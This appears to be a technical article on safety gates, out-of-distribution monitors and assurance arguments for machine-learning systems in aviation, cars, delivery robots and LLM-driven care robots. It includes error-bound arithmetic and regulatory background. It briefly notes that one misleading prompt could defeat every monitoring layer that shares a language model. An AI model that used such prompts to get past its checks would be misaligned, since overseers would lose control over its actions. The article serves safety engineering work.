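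In the ACAS Xu case, the proof covers only one speed for each aircraft, so a monitor that enforced those speeds exactly would refuse nearly every encounter. To avoid this, the developers would first need a proof over ranges of speeds, like the group's later version with five inputs. They would also need a larger fallback, because the stored parts of the table cover only the failed boxes at the two fixed speeds.

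The monitor would also depend on the speed sensors, so the developers would have to assume a limit on the sensors' error. They could monitor that limit too, but eventually someone has to accept an assumption without a monitor. Replacing an assumption about aircraft speeds with one about sensor error is still worthwhile, because developers can test a sensor's error in a laboratory but can't test in advance how fast every other aircraft will fly.

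Borg and colleagues wrote an assurance case for SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK's OOD monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The monitor computes the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, and a large difference suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

The fallback is the hardest part of the argument for a system like this. If the car doesn't brake after a refusal, refusing an image of a pedestrian has the same effect as failing to recognise the pedestrian. If the car brakes after every refusal, the car behind may hit it. The developers therefore need to know how often the monitor misses unusual images and how often it refuses ordinary ones. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting numerical targets for both rates, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

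### Four ways a gated system can fail

To combine the evidence, let the region include every condition that a monitor checks, and count any alarm as a refusal. The probability that the system fails is then at most the sum of four probabilities:

> Pr(failure) ≤
> Pr(the model fails on an accepted input inside the region, although the assumptions hold)
> + Pr(the gate accepts an input outside the region)
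> + Pr(the gate refuses and the fallback fails)
> + Pr(an unmonitored assumption is false)

Every failure belongs to at least one of the four groups. Either an unmonitored assumption was false, or all of them held. If they held and the gate refused the input, the fallback failed. If they held and the gate accepted the input, the input was either outside the region or inside it. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of the four groups' probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent.

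Suppose a delivery robot uses a camera to decide when to cross a road. The following numbers are invented. Out of a million crossings, 20,000 are outside the region, and the gate accepts 0.5 percent of those. It also needlessly refuses 30,000 crossings inside the region. A remote operator handles all refusals and makes a dangerous mistake in 1 percent of them. The model has a statistical guarantee of at most one error per 100,000 accepted crossings inside the region, and an unmonitored assumption is false in one crossing out of 5,000. The last column shows a stricter gate that halves the misses but doubles the needless refusals:

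| Source of failure | Original gate, per million crossings | Stricter gate, per million crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails inside the region | 10 | 9 |
| Gate accepts an input outside the region | 100 | 50 |
| Fallback fails after a refusal | 499 | 800 |
| Unmonitored assumption is false | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 809 | 1,059 |

The remote operator accounts for more than half of the total, so the stricter gate makes the bound worse. Even a gate that missed nothing would lower the total by only about 12 percent, and improving the model would hardly lower it, whereas halving the operator's error rate would lower it by 31 percent.

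The bound is pessimistic because it treats every accepted input outside the region as a failure, although the model may often be correct on those inputs. A developer with evidence of how often it is correct on them can use a smaller bound.

The figure of 200 per million for the unmonitored assumption could represent two different risks. An assumption about the road surface may fail at scattered crossings, while an assumption about the units in a settings file shared by all robots may have a one-in-5,000 chance of being false, in which case it is false at every crossing. Both average 200 per million, but only the second could make the whole fleet unsafe at once. The assurance case should state which kind of risk each figure represents.

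### How many cases a gate has to catch

The developer of an exact gate can prove that it accepts nothing outside the region, so tests only have to check the implementation. A learned gate needs a measured miss rate. If the true miss rate is *m*, the gate catches all of *n* independent out-of-region cases with probability

> (1 − *m*)ⁿ

For *m* = 0.01 and *n* = 299, this is just under 0.05. A gate that misses 1 percent or more of such cases therefore has less than a 5 percent chance of passing the test, so a pass supports a miss rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The approximation *n* = 3/*m* gives 300. Supporting the robot's miss rate of 0.5 percent would take 598 cases without a miss, and supporting a miss rate of 0.1 percent would take 2,995.

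A good gate can fail such a test. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent has a 22 percent chance of catching all 299 cases, and one with a true miss rate of 0.1 percent has a 74 percent chance. A developer who wants to allow one miss needs 473 cases to support the same 1 percent claim and has to choose that plan before testing.

If the developer adjusts the gate after a failure, they must test the new version on fresh cases. But fresh cases aren't enough if the developer keeps trying until a version passes. If 20 versions each have a miss rate of 1 percent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes its own 299-case test by luck.

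### Which cases to choose

Finding 300 difficult images is much easier than finding 300 independent draws from the out-of-region inputs the system will receive. A camera that takes 20 images a second collects 300 in 15 seconds, but if they all show the same patch of fog, they are closer to one independent case than to 300.

The mix of cases matters even more. The image-property monitor in the landing experiment refused every image with medium Gaussian noise, so a test on 300 such images would have supported a claimed miss rate below 1 percent. But it accepted about 81 percent of images with medium frosted blur. If 90 percent of damaged images in use were noisy and 10 percent were blurred, it would miss about 8 percent of them. Testing each kind of damage separately avoids this mistake, but supporting a 1 percent limit for each of ten kinds would take about 3,000 cases in total.

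Developers also have to consider kinds of input they haven't thought of. Suppose they collect 300 independent incidents from real use and sort them by cause, and 12 causes appear only once. The Good–Turing method estimates how often unseen causes will occur by dividing the number of causes seen once by the number of incidents. Here that is 12 divided by 300, so about 4 percent of future incidents would have a cause missing from the collection. If the gate missed all of those, it could not reach a 1 percent miss rate, however well it did on the known causes.

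Hodge and colleagues review generative methods for producing more test images, including images near the edge of the training data and images of rare objects. These images can reveal blind spots, but the generator determines how often each kind appears, so a miss rate measured on them can't be used as the miss rate on the road. Without a representative sample from real use, developers should claim a miss rate for named conditions, such as fog and glare, and treat other conditions as a separate unmonitored risk.

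### When model and gate fail together

A gate is least useful if it fails on the same inputs as the model. Suppose the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, and the gate misses 1 percent of those errors. The residual hazard is then 0.01 percent of all inputs. If a tenth of the model's errors have a cause that also makes the gate miss them, the residual hazard rises to 0.109 percent, about 11 times as much. Cutting the gate's miss rate on the other errors tenfold lowers it only to 0.101 percent.

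A dirty lens can make the model and gate fail together if they use the same camera. Mislabelled training images can do the same. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 OOD detection methods in which unreliable labels clearly reduced detection performance, in ways that were hard to predict. Many of the methods couldn't distinguish misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

Running the gate as a separate program removes only some of the causes that could make the gate and the model fail together. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model, whose performance is closely tied to the model's, from detectors that wrap around it and give an independent prediction. But a separate program trained on the same images as the model can still fail on the same inputs. The landing system's monitor of position and attitude avoids this problem because it doesn't use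 the camera.

The four-part bound remains valid when failures share a cause, but only if each number is measured on the inputs it applies to. For example, the robot's remote operator may make a mistake in 0.1 percent of ordinary crossings but 1 percent of refused ones, because the fog that triggers a refusal also obscures the operator's video. The bound must use the 1 percent rate. Likewise, to estimate the residual hazard, developers should test the gate on inputs the model gets wrong instead of multiplying two separately measured error rates.

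### What aviation authorities ask for

The European regulator, EASA, sets out its expectations in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not yet definitive guidance, and can apply them to an individual certification project.

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its AI component. To build a gate, the developer has to derive the ODD from the system's operational domain, then translate the ODD into limits that software can check. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on this translation. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) offered what they called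 a first rigorous characterisation of ODDs for such products in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that an authority can put to a developer. Several apply directly to a gated system:

| EASA's question, in short | Where a gated system needs an answer |
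|---|---|
| What are the limits of the intended operational domain, and what should the system not be used for? | Verified region, ODD and permitted purposes |
| Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? | Test cases for the gate and the fallback |
| How does the operator detect and manage data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour? | Runtime monitors and the response to alarms |
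| Is the human role realistic in abnormal operations? | Staffing and reaction time after refusals |

These questions are non-binding starting points for discussion. EASA also argues that an organisation should qualify an AI-based tool if it relies on the tool's output for safety without checking that output independently. This could apply to an AI tool that labels the test cases for a gate.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this rulemaking, starts with a general framework and guidance, then calls for changes to the rules for individual fields, such as airworthiness and air traffic management.

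The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to be transparent and open to scrutiny after a failure. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A gate can record which inputs it accepted and why, but that record doesn't show how the network processed them.

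AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the first proposal and a new concept paper among its recent work, but no second proposal.

The new concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. If nobody is present, a person can't serve as the fallback, so the developer needs an automatic one with its own evidence.

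The industry standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards organisations, started work in 2019 on guidance for aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE calls the guidance ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's target was then June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Companion documents with use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027.

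### Updating the argument during use

An ordinary assurance case describes what the developers knew before deployment. A dynamic assurance case also uses data from the system's monitors and changes the permitted operation if a claim no longer has enough support. Researchers have applied the idea to an aircraft that uses machine learning to find its way while taxiing.

Suppose the delivery robot's operator has promised at most 1,000 failures per million crossings. The initial bound of 809 meets this target. After some months, the gate is refusing 10.8 percent of crossings instead of the expected 5 percent. The share of crossings outside the region may have risen from 2 to 8 percent, which would raise the bound to 1,687. Or the gate may have become too strict on ordinary crossings, which would raise the bound to 1,387. The operator can't tell from the refusal rate alone which explanation is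 right, but the bound exceeds the target in both cases. The operator should therefore restrict the service before investigating.

Refusals are easy to count, but a gate doesn't record its misses. A year without alarms may mean the robot stayed inside the region or the gate didn't detect that it had left. To look for misses, the operator has to check a random sample of accepted crossings. In the original example, only one accepted crossing in about 9,500 is outside the region, so people would have to check about 28,500 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

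An operator who recalculates an ordinary confidence limit every day will eventually get a misleading one, so frequent updates also call for methods that allow continual checking, such as test martingales. A cautious operator would let software restrict the system automatically but require a person's approval to relax any restriction.

Hodge and colleagues say that developers need an update strategy that defines how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct the problem. Few published systems connect all of these. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for monitoring, documenting and governing machine learning in use. The tools rarely linked monitor readings, model history, human responsibility and compliance evidence in a closed loop, and relatively few studies tested their tools in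 realistic production settings. The review covers far more than safety-critical systems, and its two screeners initially agreed only weakly on which full papers to include, so it gives only a broad impression.

### Layered contracts for language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model can turn an instruction into a plan and carry it out with software tools or a robot. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assurance argument for such agents. Each of the three layers has a contract, made up of an assumption and a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

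Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods. Three layers check the plan:

1. **The user layer** checks the plan against the caregiver's intentions, permissions and the home's rules before the robot observes its surroundings.
2. **The operational layer** uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is in its ODD. It blocks a visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure there.
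3. **The functional layer** controls movement and force while the robot acts, and stops it when a resident enters the corridor.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover all of this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. The written plan can't show whether furniture will block the robot's path in Room 18. Input gates have a similar limit, because they can't distinguish between two situations that give them the same input.

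The group assigns illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 to the layers. Subtracting the three failure probabilities from 1 gives a lower bound of 0.77 on the probability that all three guarantees hold. If the layers are independent, that probability is 0.787. If each layer's success makes the next layer more likely to succeed, the group suggests conditional probabilities of 0.94 for the operational layer and 0.96 for the functional layer. The probability that all three guarantees hold is then 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, so about one task in seven still violates at least one guarantee.

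The paper wrongly presents one of its four formulas as a lower bound when it is an upper bound. The formula adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together to the 0.77, which gives 0.83, but this sum counts a failure of all three layers too many times. The paper's exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826, which is below 0.83. Adding only two of the three pairs would give a valid lower bound of 0.81.

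The example's numbers are also inconsistent. The calculations that give 0.826 and 0.857 both use exact formulas for the same probability, so their results should match. The conditional probabilities imply that the first two layers fail together in 4.3 percent of cases, whereas the other calculation assumes 2 percent. The group presents the numbers only as an illustration, but a developer who combined estimates from separate tests could make the same mistake without noticing.

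Real estimates would be hard to obtain. Each of an agent's steps depends on earlier ones, so the steps aren't independent samples, and a new version of the language model requires new measurements. If several layers use the same language model, one misleading prompt may defeat them all. Bensalem and colleagues note that such shared failures make the independence calculation too pessimistic, as they do for monitors whose assumptions must all hold. They suggest using different language models, or a functional layer based on a separate model of the robot's movement. They describe the bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates ready for use today.

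The claim that three layers are necessary is also limited, because the paper counts a single program that runs the three checks in sequence as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. The proof therefore supports having three checks at different times. The argument for putting them in separate components is mainly that each check is then easier to audit. The boundaries between the checks can also blur. For example, the robot can consult a timetable of rest periods in advance, but it needs its sensors to notice a resident who has fallen asleep early.

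Bensalem and colleagues discuss other objections to their own proposal. Some developers would prefer to train safe behaviour directly into the model. The group considers this a useful addition to contracts but unlikely to replace them. Three successive checks may take too long for fast control, so the group limits the proposal to agents that have time to plan. The contracts also don't require the agent to accomplish anything, so a layer could satisfy them by blocking every action.
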